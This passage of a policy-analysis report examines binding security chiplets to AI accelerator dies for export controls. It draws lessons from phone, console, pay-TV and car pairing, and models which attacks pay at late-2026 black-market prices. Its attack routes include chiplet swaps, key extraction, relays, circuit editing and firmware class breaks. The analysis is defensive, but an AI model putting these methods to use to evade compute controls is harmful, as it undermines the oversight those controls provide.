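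The report is more relevant to packages whose assembler can't be trusted. Such an assembler could make the security chiplet easier for future owners to remove by using weak solder under that one die and leaving out its underfill, and the accelerator would still pass every electrical test. Auditors who randomly sample packages to check the pairing records could also cut a few of them open and inspect the joints.

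## What pairing achieved in phones, game consoles, pay television and cars

The best available evidence of how pairing fares after sale comes from phones, game consoles, television receivers and cars. They have had paired parts for years, and some have faced large numbers of skilled attackers. No paired accelerator is on sale, so there is no record of how owners would attack one.

### Fingerprint sensors in phones

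The pairing in Apple's phones is the closest in engineering to binding compute dies to a security chiplet. An iPhone with Touch ID has a fingerprint sensor outside the main chip. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of that chip, compares each reading with the stored fingerprint, but the readings reach it through the phone's ordinary processor. According to Apple, the factory gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a random shared key that is different for every pair. The two use it to agree on a session key that encrypts and authenticates the readings, so the processor can forward them but can't read them.

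Each iPhone and its Touch ID sensor share a secret that is different for each pair, so the phone rejects a genuine sensor from another iPhone as well as an imitation. iDownloadBlog's *An in-depth look at how Touch ID, A7, and Secure Enclave boost* reports that replacing either the sensor or the main circuit board on the iPhone 5s stopped fingerprint recognition. The owner could still unlock the phone with a passcode.

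A software update in late 2015 made the consequences much worse. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) found that some iPhones and iPads stopped working altogether after their owners downloaded it, and showed "error 53". Many of these owners had previously gone to an independent repairer, usually for a cracked screen. The sensor sits in the home button, next to the screen, so a screen repair could easily leave a phone with a sensor that its Secure Enclave didn't recognise. In February 2016 Apple released another update that let owners restore their phones.

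Apple could reverse the block because it was in software. No update could reverse a block built into a compute die's circuits. The affected phones had worked for some time after their repairs, until the new software arrived. An accelerator maker that tightened a partner check through new firmware could likewise stop many machines on the same day, including some with legitimate repairs.

In Australia, Apple admitted telling at least 275 customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because someone other than Apple had repaired their device. The Federal Court ordered it to pay A$9 million (ACCC, *iPhone and iPad misrepresentations cost Apple Inc $9 million in penalties*), or US$6.6 million (Fleishman, 2018, *Australia Fines Apple Millions for Refusing To Repair Bricked iPhones*). The penalty was for the misleading statements, and the pairing itself remained legal.

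### Repair laws and data-centre hardware

Some American states, including Oregon and Colorado, have since restricted the practice directly. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) and Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) both define parts pairing as "using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier". Under both, a maker may not use it to reduce a device's performance or to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement part, even one the maker hasn't approved.

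A compute die that won't work with a genuine chiplet from another accelerator does almost exactly what these laws prohibit. Oregon's law doesn't apply to data centres, because it covers goods that people generally use at home and excludes products that were never on retail sale to consumers. Colorado's law covers almost any hardware that depends on digital electronics, including hardware sold to businesses. Its ban on pairing applies to products first made after 1 January 2026. The law's many exemptions include game consoles, medical devices and some television set-top boxes, but not servers.

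Colorado's law therefore appears to apply to accelerators in the state's data centres. Supporters read it that way. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* quotes one who was excited that it would protect server repairs. Opponents seem to agree, since they tried to change the law. Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026) records a bill to exempt information technology intended for critical infrastructure. The bill passed the Senate by 22 votes to 13, but a House committee rejected it by 7 to 4 on 27 April 2026.

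If a maker tried to sell bound accelerators in Colorado, the arguments over a failed bill to exempt some IT equipment from the state's right-to-repair law would probably return. The Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails* reports that one of the bill's sponsors warned that hostile countries could use repair instructions to reverse-engineer vital systems. A retired repairman replied that power plants and shops use the same servers, so an exemption for one would in practice cover the other. Another sponsor said that every other state with a similar law already exempts critical infrastructure.

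A maker of bound accelerators would have at least two possible defences in Colorado. The law's definition refers to software, so a partner check in fixed circuits may fall outside it. The law also doesn't authorise anyone to alter equipment in ways that break federal or state law. If a federal law required the security chiplet, an owner could hardly rely on Colorado's law to replace it with an imitation. It is less clear whether the maker could still refuse a genuine chiplet with the same function. A maker that added binding voluntarily would be in a weaker position.

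The courts have had little chance to settle such questions. *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (Bode, 2026) describes cases against makers of payment terminals, meeting cameras and video equipment over access to parts, tools, manuals and software.

Other places are more tolerant of pairing. Texas lets makers require remote authorisation before a replacement part works, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) says makers of certain goods should not use hardware or software techniques that impede repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. The directive concerns goods bought by consumers, so it would not cover accelerators bought by a cloud company.

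iFixit reports that while Colorado was debating its law, Apple promised to allow the pairing of used genuine parts in the iPhone 15 and later models. This is a sensible compromise for phones, but the same policy for accelerators would let an owner fit a genuine security chiplet from a scrapped unit, which is one of the attacks that binding has to stop.

### The Xbox 360 and its disc drive

Phone makers mostly contend with thieves and repairers, while console makers have long contended with owners who want to run copied games. Microsoft's Xbox 360, launched in 2005, paired each console with its own DVD drive, which helped enforce copy protection by checking whether a disc was an original. According to RetroSix's repair guide *Re-key DVD Drive (Xbox 360)*, a key links the drive to the console, and another drive can replace the original if it has a copy of that key.

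The pairing therefore depended on keeping the key secret from someone who had physical access to both parts. Attackers still obtained keys, but each key worked for only one console, so they had to repeat the work on every unit.

Attackers also changed the software inside the drive. *Copy Protection Wars*, a 2007 talk by the security company Cryptography Research, listed firmware hacks for the Xbox 360's drive. A drive with altered firmware could present copied discs as originals while keeping the right key, so the console would accept it. The firmware certificate exchanged at boot is meant to prevent a security chiplet with altered firmware from being accepted in the same way.

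The same console had a weaker check on its hard drive than on its DVD drive. It looked for a valid record in a reserved area of the disk. Owners of ordinary hard drives could download a valid record from the internet and use it on their own drives, according to Eaton Works' *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine* (2023). The record showed that a drive was a genuine model but didn't tie it to a particular console. One copied record could therefore work for everyone, whereas a DVD drive's key was useful only with its own console.

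Both checks still relied on the console to act on the result. Eaton Works reports that once hackers could run modified system software, the hard-drive check was one of the first things they removed. They didn't need a key or a valid record to do so. The equivalent for an accelerator would be an attack on the enforcement point.

Microsoft still had some power over these owners because a modified console lost access to Xbox Live, its online service. Eaton Works adds that Microsoft could detect the copied hard-drive records. Copies are easy to notice if many consoles report the same supposedly unique drive. A registry of security chiplets could expose a copied identity in the same way, but only if the accelerators report to it.

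The first Xbox, from 2001, had an even more basic weakness. According to *Xbox 360*, a technical history of the later console, Microsoft couldn't get Intel or NVIDIA to adapt their chips, so it put the security circuits outside the two main chips, where they were vulnerable. An accelerator with its enforcement point outside the compute die would have the same weakness.

### One television card for many receivers

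Pay television has the closest parallel to one security chiplet serving many compute dies. A broadcaster encrypts its channels with a key called the control word, which changes every few seconds. In many systems, a smart card in the subscriber's receiver works out each new control word and passes it to the receiver, which decrypts the picture. In card sharing, one subscriber captures the control words as they leave the card and sends them over the internet to receivers without a subscription. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) illustrates this with one subscribed receiver feeding many pirate ones.

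Sharing takes little bandwidth because the control word is short and every receiver needs the same one. If it has 64 bits and changes every 10 seconds, each receiver needs only 6.4 bits per second, so a connection of 1 megabit per second could in principle supply about 156,000 receivers. Pirates don't have to copy the card or extract its secrets. Sharing became practical for ordinary viewers as permanent home internet connections spread.

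The pay-television industry responded by pairing the card with the receiver. As Rambus explains, the card encrypts each control word with a pairing key, and the chip in its own receiver decrypts it with the same key. Other receivers therefore can't use messages captured between the two. But the control word still has to exist unencrypted somewhere, and attackers learned to extract it from the receiver's chip and share it as before.

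Rambus sells security circuits for these chips, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious, but the industry did go further in the same direction. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* describes cardless systems that keep all the keys inside the receiver's main chip, where they never cross an exposed connection. The article predicted that this would reduce control-word sharing. The industry's choice resembles the one between a separate security chiplet and a security function on the compute die, and it partly moved towards the single chip.

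An accelerator has a major advantage over a television receiver because each compute die can require a reply to its own nonce, so an attacker can't simply copy one chiplet's messages to a thousand accelerators. In television, the same encrypted signal has to work for every subscriber, so a broadcaster can't easily give each receiver its own control words.

TV Technology expected television pirates to turn to redistributing decrypted programmes, which bypasses the keys and which a paying subscriber can do with a genuine receiver. An accelerator's owner could do something similar by renting computing time to a forbidden customer or passing on the weights of a finished AI model. Binding wouldn't detect either, because the compute dies would still have their own chiplet and valid permissions.

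### Cars that need the right key

The best measurements of how much a paired lock achieves come from cars. An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, which stops thieves from hot-wiring the car (starting the engine by connecting wires). The European Union made immobilisers mandatory in new cars from October 1998.

The most useful study is *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), which used Dutch records from 1995 to 2008 for 24 car models. Immobilisers became standard in these models in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the researchers could separate the effect of immobilisers from the general fall in theft, the age of each car and the differences between models. Each of the 3,597 observations was the theft rate for cars of one model and age in one year.

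The working paper reports that immobilisers reduced thefts of the cars that had them by 72 per cent. Thefts of older cars without them rose by 26 per cent as some thieves changed targets, leaving a net reduction of 46 per cent. These percentages are approximate because they are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, read directly as percentages. Converted properly, they become a fall of 51 per cent (1 − e⁻⁰·⁷²), a rise of 30 per cent and a net reduction of 37 per cent. The later journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives an overall reduction of 40 per cent.

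That was a very good return for a device that cost about €50. In the journal version, Van Ours and Vollaard calculate that 34 cars needed an immobiliser to prevent one theft, at a cost of €1,700. They cite estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft. The figure of 34 is consistent with the working paper's assumptions that thieves took 0.5 per cent of cars a year and that a car lasted 14.5 years, since 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.005 × 14.5) ≈ 34.

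The result for expensive cars is less encouraging for accelerators. Thefts fell by about 49 per cent for city cars and 53 per cent for the next class up (converted from logarithms as before), but by only 15 per cent for executive cars, which cost about €50,000, and that estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Before immobilisers, thieves took relatively new executive cars about four times as often as city cars. Van Ours and Vollaard think immobilisers mainly deterred occasional offenders who wanted a car for a joyride, and that professionals who stole cars to sell were harder to stop.

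Professional thieves at first avoided the electronics by stealing keys from showrooms, restaurants and homes, or by taking the car away on a truck. About ten years after immobilisers appeared, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. This required preparation and technical knowledge, and the immobilisers' protective effect stayed roughly constant over the ten years that the study covered for each model. The data end in 2008, so they don't cover more recent thefts, such as those in which thieves relay the radio signal of a keyless car's key.

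Just as thieves shifted towards older cars without immobilisers, restricted buyers would have a strong reason to seek out older accelerators without binding, which would remain in use for years even if binding worked perfectly. The supply of recent cars without immobilisers shrank over time, and the supply of useful accelerators without binding would shrink faster because accelerators become obsolete sooner than cars.

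### What doesn't carry over to accelerators

These products differ from accelerators in who wants the lock to work. A car's owner wants the immobiliser to work and reports a theft to the police, and a thief usually has only a short time alone with the car. An accelerator's owner could spend months attacking the lock in private and would have no reason to report a successful attack. Consoles and television receivers are better comparisons in this respect, but there are no equally good measurements of how much their pairing reduced piracy.

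Attackers can also justify more work on a more valuable unit. A week of expert work per unit makes little sense for a console or receiver that costs a few hundred dollars, but it might for an H100 worth $45,000 or more on the Chinese black market. Pairing forced console attackers to treat each drive separately, which would be a smaller obstacle with accelerators if the work were equally easy. Immobilisers achieved the least in executive cars, which are the closest to accelerators in price.

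Far fewer people could attack an accelerator, however. Millions of households owned consoles, and hobbyists published what they found, so one hard-drive record could spread over the internet. Companies and governments own most advanced accelerators. Some of them could pay for a professional laboratory, and they might keep a successful method secret. The maker could then take much longer to learn of the method than Microsoft took to learn of published hacks.

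Online checks helped Microsoft because players wanted to use its online service. A satellite receiver can work without sending anything back, so the broadcaster may never see how many receivers use one card. An accelerator could resemble either case, depending on whether it needs regular licences from outside. If it does, the authoriser can look for copied identities and refuse to renew their licences. If its security chiplet can give permission indefinitely without outside contact, a cluster in a closed building would be as hard to observe as a satellite receiver.

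Pairing should work better in accelerators mainly because the physical connection is harder to reach. A television card slides out of its slot by design, the console's DVD drive uses an ordinary computer cable, and repair shops routinely replace phone screens along with their sensors. Few hobbyists have the equipment or skills to reach the wires between two dies. But people who attacked consoles and receivers also targeted the chip that acted on the result of the pairing check, and a well-protected connection would give an accelerator's owner more reason to do the same.

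## The attacker's cost per working accelerator

An owner who wants to escape a restriction will usually pick the cheapest attack that works. A short calculation shows when an attack is worth the money and how much each protective measure changes that result.

### When an attack pays

The calculation uses five quantities:

- F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, including equipment, staff and the units ruined while learning.
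- c is the cost of each attempt on a unit.
- s is the share of attempts that produce a working accelerator without the restriction.
- V is the value of an unrestricted accelerator.
- S is the value of the same accelerator if the attacker leaves it alone and accepts the restriction.

Each attempt brings in sV on average. It costs c, and the attacker also gives up a restricted accelerator worth S. The average gain per attempt is therefore sV − c − S, and the attack pays once the number of attempts exceeds

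F / (sV − c − S).

If the gain is zero or negative, the attack never pays, however many units the attacker owns.

Assume that V is $30,000, c is $3,000, S is $10,000 and F is $22 million. If 80 per cent of units survive, the average gain per attempt is 24,000 − 3,000 − 10,000 = $11,000, and the attacker recovers F after 2,000 attempts. If fewer than 43 per cent survive (13,000 ÷ 30,000), the average attempt loses money and the attacker never recovers F.

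After n attempts, each working accelerator has cost the attacker (F/n + c + S)/s. This cost is $30,000 after 2,000 attempts, the same as V, and $17,625 after 20,000. It can't fall below $16,250, because at this survival rate the attacker uses up 1.25 restricted accelerators for every one that works.

The value of the restricted accelerator, S, matters as much as any feature of the hardware. If S were $20,000 instead of $10,000, the gain would shrink to $1,000 and the attack would need 22,000 attempts to pay off. Owners therefore have little reason to attack a restriction that still lets them do most of what they want. But if the accelerator has stopped because its licence ran out, S may be close to zero. The attack then pays off after about 1,050 attempts, and a survival rate just above 10 per cent is enough to make it profitable.

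### Prices in late 2026

NVIDIA's B300 has no bound security chiplet, but its price in China shows what an unrestricted accelerator is worth to buyers excluded by American export rules. In April 2026, a server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Pan, Mo and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attributed the Chinese price to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. By 26 November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

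Dividing the Chinese prices by eight gives $125,000 per accelerator in April and $425,000 in November. The American price was $68,750 in April, and Ferreira's ratio implies $71,000 to $85,000 in November. An owner who obeyed the restriction could use the accelerator where the rules allow it, or sell it there for roughly the American price, so $75,000 is a reasonable value for S. There are no good sources for F, c or s, so the table keeps the earlier assumptions of $22 million, $3,000 and 80 per cent.

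| Prices | V | S | Gain per attempt | Attempts needed | Lowest survival rate that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | $30,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 2,000 | 43% |
| April 2026 | $125,000 | $68,750 | $28,250 | 779 | 57% |
| Late November 2026 | $425,000 | $75,000 | $262,000 | 84 | 18% |

At the November prices, the attacker could recover the development cost with the accelerators from eleven servers. The attack would eventually be profitable even if each attempt cost $260,000.

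The November figure probably overstates V. It is the highest asking price, and it covers the server's processors, memory and network equipment as well as its accelerators. An attacker who unlocked thousands of accelerators would also push the price down. NVIDIA told Reuters that it doesn't service or support diverted systems, so they are worth less to a buyer than the same machines bought legally. But even at half the price, the attack would pay for itself after about 240 attempts. The price difference between April and November is larger than any change a package designer could expect to make in c, so whether an attack is worthwhile may depend more on the market than on the engineering.

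### Renting, smuggling and older accelerators

Nobody should pay more for an unlocked accelerator than for an equally good alternative, the most obvious being a rented one. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, or about $95,000 for a year of continuous use. At that rate, $425,000 would cover four and a half years, including electricity and maintenance. If a buyer valued an accelerator at three years' rent, or $285,000, the attack would need 147 attempts instead of 84.

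But Chinese companies are losing this option. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that renting abroad and buying permitted cards were becoming harder for them. A week later the American government announced a rule against remote access, which took effect on 19 November. Sellers then offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Data centres in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American buyers, and rental prices dipped.

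The rule therefore probably raises V, because excluded buyers have fewer alternatives, and slightly lowers S, because more supply is available to permitted buyers. Both changes make unlocking more profitable, so a government that closes the rental market needs stronger binding than one that leaves it open, though this isn't necessarily an argument against the rule.

An attacker could also rent accelerators inside China. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit* gives rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on one-year contracts in spring 2026. At the article's exchange rate, that is about $41,000 per accelerator per year, so renting an accelerator for three years costs about as much as buying it at the April price. Someone still has to smuggle the server into China before it can be rented out.

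Older hardware limits V too, but less tightly. Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in October, or $24,000 a year, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). James reports that Chinese buyers were also converting gaming cards for AI work. Several slower accelerators can often replace one fast one if the buyer has enough electricity and space.

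As long as smugglers sell unbound B300s, their price limits V for a bound accelerator of similar performance. That limit disappears as unbound accelerators become obsolete. If binding worked well for several years, a successful attack would therefore become more valuable, and a design that seemed secure at launch might later need a higher c or a lower s.

### The attack routes compared

The formula gives very different results for different attacks. F is $22 million for every attack in the next table, so only the work on each unit differs. The values of c and s are invented for illustration, because nobody has published these figures for an accelerator.

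| Attack | c | s | Attempts needed, assumed prices | Attempts needed, November prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chiplet from another unit, no pairing | $5,000 | 60% | 7,300 | 126 |
| Genuine chiplet from another unit, with pairing | $5,000 | 0% | Never pays | Never pays |
| Imitation with the original chiplet's private key | $20,000 | 42% | Never pays | 263 |
| Relay to the original chiplet | $10,000 | 50% | Never pays | 173 |
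| Circuit editing at the enforcement point | $50,000 | 50% | Never pays | 251 |
| Software flaw or stolen signing key | $0 | 100% | 1,100 | 63 |

**Removal** isn't in the table because its result depends on whether the compute dies are disabled by default. If they are, s is zero and better tools don't help the attacker. Otherwise, c and F are tiny and nearly every unit survives.

**Swapping in a genuine chiplet** could be fairly cheap without pairing. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage silicon from dead boards of banned graphics processors and modify it by hand, so a dead accelerator could supply the replacement chiplet. The survival rate would depend on the joints, and published rework yields are for unfinished modules, not accelerators on sale. Pairing stops this attack completely and requires a few hundred fuse bits per compute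 die.

An imitation can still pass if the attacker extracts the private key from the original chiplet, but extraction and refitting must then both succeed on the same unit. If extraction works on 70 per cent of units and refitting on 60 per cent, only 42 per cent survive both. That is just below the threshold at the assumed prices, even before counting the higher cost of each attempt. Because the success rates multiply, a designer can reduce the attacker's yield by requiring several steps that each ruin some units.

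For the **relay**, the table assumes that location is the only restriction. If the licence also limits how much work the accelerator may do, the attacker gains less than V. Unlike the other attacks, the relay also has a running cost, because the attacker has to keep it connected.

**Attacks on the enforcement point** either disturb a working circuit so that it makes a mistake at a critical moment (fault injection) or permanently change the silicon (circuit editing). The formula fits circuit editing well, because a failed edit may ruin the die, but it fits fault injection less well, because a failed disturbance often leaves the die unharmed and the attacker can try again. In that case, the cost per unit is the cost of one try divided by its chance of success. If a try cost $1 and succeeded once in 10,000 times (both illustrative), unlocking an accelerator would cost about $10,000, and the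 attacker might have to pay that again after every boot.

Petrie argues that disturbing a single security mechanism is usually unreliable, and that features on the newest chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. These arguments suggest a high c and a low s, but they come from a design proposal rather than tests on an accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam tools are getting cheaper. Chipmakers also need ways to inspect and modify faulty chips, and attackers can use the same methods. A value of c measured today could therefore be too high in five years, while the accelerator is still in service.

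### Which measures change which quantity

| Measure | Main effect on the attacker | Does it help if the attacker can forge licences? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | s falls to zero for simple removal | No |
| Pairing | s falls to zero for a swapped chiplet; c rises for an imitation, because every unit has a different key | No |
| Session keys and short permissions | c rises, because the original chiplet has to stay connected | No |
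| Time limit on replies | s falls to zero for a distant relay | No |
| Delay fingerprint | F rises, because an imitation needs precise tuning; s falls | No |
| Hardened resin, fine joints or stacking | c rises and s falls | No |
| Circuits that detect faults | F rises, and so does the number of tries | No |
| Thousands of enforcement points | c rises and s falls | Only if they use different keys and designs |
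| Different signing keys for each batch | F rises if the attacker has to steal each key separately | Yes, for the other batches |

The best measures in this table reduce s to zero, because the attack is then unprofitable at any accelerator price. Measures that only raise F are weaker against large attackers. If F doubled to $44 million, the attack in the first example would need 4,000 attempts instead of 2,000, but an attacker with 100,000 units would pay only $220 more per attempt.

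Lowering s generally reduces the attacker's gain more than raising c by a similar proportion does, because a failed attempt costs the attacker the whole accelerator, which is usually worth much more than the labour. At the assumed prices, doubling c from $3,000 to $6,000 reduces the gain to $8,000, while halving s from 80 to 40 per cent turns it into a $1,000 loss.

### Class breaks

The last column of the table is mostly "no" because an attacker who can forge licences doesn't have to touch the package. The genuine chiplet stays in place, passes every check and gives the compute dies permission to run. A flaw in the chiplet's firmware that let anyone obtain a permission would have the same effect.

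For such a class break, c is close to zero and s is close to one, so nearly all of the attack's cost is F. If an attacker unlocks 100,000 accelerators at the November prices using the physical attack from the first example, each working unit costs (220 + 3,000 + 75,000)/0.8 = $97,775, or about $22,800 more than the restricted unit was worth. With a class break that also cost $22 million to develop, the extra cost is about $220 per unit, roughly a hundredth as much.

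The class break is also much faster. The two Chinese repair companies whose capacity is known can together handle 8,400 accelerators a year. If they could do this far more difficult work at the same rate, 100,000 units would take them about twelve years. An owner could install forged licences on the same fleet within days.

Using different keys for different batches limits the damage only if the keys are stored in different places. If a maker keeps ten keys in one guarded room, a thief who gets in may take all ten. Using different designs can similarly limit the damage from a software flaw, but each design adds to the maker's development and testing work.

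The maker can repair a firmware flaw by publishing a corrected version and raising the minimum version that the compute dies accept. But an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install the correction, so the repair works only if the accelerator needs something from outside, such as a new licence that the authoriser issues only to updated chiplets. Even this fails if the flaw lets the owner create permissions without a licence, or if the thief has the licensing key.

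This suggests that money is better spent on finding flaws and guarding keys than on the package, at least once the cheap physical attacks no longer work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends an open research programme of about $30 million over three years to develop a guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure, or $30 per accelerator if spread over a million of them. An attacker could spend a similar sum on a single flaw, whereas the defenders would have to find every serious one.

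### Attackers who must stay hidden

The formula so far treats every attacker as a business, but some would lose far more than money if caught. Petrie and Aarne expect the attacker under domestic regulation to be an AI company that fears whistleblowers. It would involve only a few trusted employees and alter only devices that it could plausibly report as lost or unavailable for inspection. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass tests, as an example of how large such a deception can become.

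Secrecy raises F, because the attacker can't openly hire specialists or buy equipment. It also limits how many units the attacker can alter, so an attack that breaks even at fewer units is easier to hide. Suppose inspectors take a random sample from a fleet of 10,000 and can always recognise an altered package. If the attacker must alter 2,000 units to break even, a sample of 20 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If 84 are enough, a sample of 100 has only a 57 per cent chance, and inspectors need to sample about 300 for a 92 per cent chance.

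This advantage disappears if inspectors can't see the alteration. O'Gara and colleagues note that larger and more complex chips make some attacks harder to carry out but also harder to detect. A class break may leave no physical trace. Petrie and Aarne add that a company might buy information about a firmware flaw because it could plausibly deny having exploited the flaw deliberately.

A state that secretly violates a treaty also has to avoid inspectors and foreign intelligence services, but Petrie and Aarne think it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It might have influenced the design of the security hardware in advance, which would reduce both F and c.

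The main threat Petrie considers for the off-switch design is a secret project by a non-state group with $1 billion. The design aims to protect against unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Spending the whole $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips would come to $100,000 per chip. With F at $1 billion and the other quantities as before, the attack would need about 91,000 attempts at the assumed prices but only about 3,800 at the November prices, so a budget of this size could now make commercial sense.

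### States that attack openly

A government that openly abandons an agreement doesn't have to worry about inspectors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could assign thousands of experts to the problem and then apply a successful method to all its accelerators. It also doesn't need to make a profit, since it may value computing power for military or political reasons far above the market price.

With a large enough fleet, F adds little to the cost per accelerator. Even $1 billion spread over a million accelerators is only $1,000 each. The state could also pay most of F in advance by experimenting secretly on a few units, and leave the agreement only when the method was ready. Binding would then protect the rest of the agreement only for as long as it took to alter the fleet.

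How long that takes depends on c and s, and nobody knows either value. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best existing secure enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the additional cost per device. The uncertainty is large enough to change the conclusion. Altering a million accelerators would cost $3 billion at $3,000 per attempt, which many governments could afford, but $100 billion at $100,000 per attempt.

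Equipment could limit an attacker more than money. If each accelerator needed 10 hours on a specialised machine that ran for 8,000 hours a year (both figures are illustrative), one machine could process 800 accelerators a year. Altering a million within a year would take 1,250 machines, before allowing for failures. But a state facing an open confrontation might be satisfied with 50,000, which 63 machines could process in a year.

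Petrie and Aarne think a system can be useful without resisting every attack, but it should make evasion cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. O'Gara and colleagues would call such a system "tamper-resistant", meaning that some relevant attackers, but not all, lack the budget to tamper with it. They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker can afford to defeat. On present evidence, binding is tamper-resistant.

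### A bound chiplet or a single die

If the security function were on the compute die, an attacker couldn't remove it, swap it or relay its messages, and could attack only the enforcement point, the keys and the software. A design with a security chiplet has these weaknesses too, because its enforcement point is also on the compute die. The connection between the dies gives the attacker more options.

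Since the attacker chooses the cheapest option, the connection can only weaken the design or leave it equally strong, other things being equal. Binding is good enough once attacking the connection costs more than attacking the enforcement point, and further spending on the connection achieves nothing. For example, if circuit editing costs the attacker $50,000 per unit, there is little reason to raise the cost of a relay from $60,000 to $200,000.

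Binding restores most of the protection lost by putting security on a separate chiplet, because it prevents removal, swaps and takeovers after boot. It only partly prevents relays, because the necessary time limits and fingerprints haven't been tested on an accelerator. Binding can't make the chiplet's own silicon harder to attack. The protection Petrie attributes to tiny features applies to chips made on processes below about 7 nanometres, so a security chiplet made on a much older and cheaper process, such as 65 nanometres, lacks it.

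The defender also has new expenses that binding doesn't recover, and binding itself creates some of them. The assembler has to bond another die, pair it and keep a registry. Each compute die needs its own keys, fuses and a circuit to check the security chiplet, which uses some of the silicon that separation was supposed to save. At the chiplet failure rate assumed earlier, scrapping accelerators whose chiplets fail would add $375 over five years to the cost of each $75,000 accelerator.

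That is a quarter to a half of the cost increase that Petrie and Aarne think developers would ordinarily accept. But they guess that developers might accept a 5 per cent increase if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong support from their leaders, or $3,750 and $15,000 per accelerator at the same price.

The best security argument for a separate die is that a small design open to inspection should have fewer undiscovered flaws, which would make class breaks less likely. Preventing even one serious flaw could easily outweigh a somewhat weaker connection. However, a maker could put the same small, published design on the compute die as a separate block, and Petrie and Aarne suggest doing so. Auditors would then have to find and check that block inside a much larger chip, which may be difficult, but there would be no separate die to bind.
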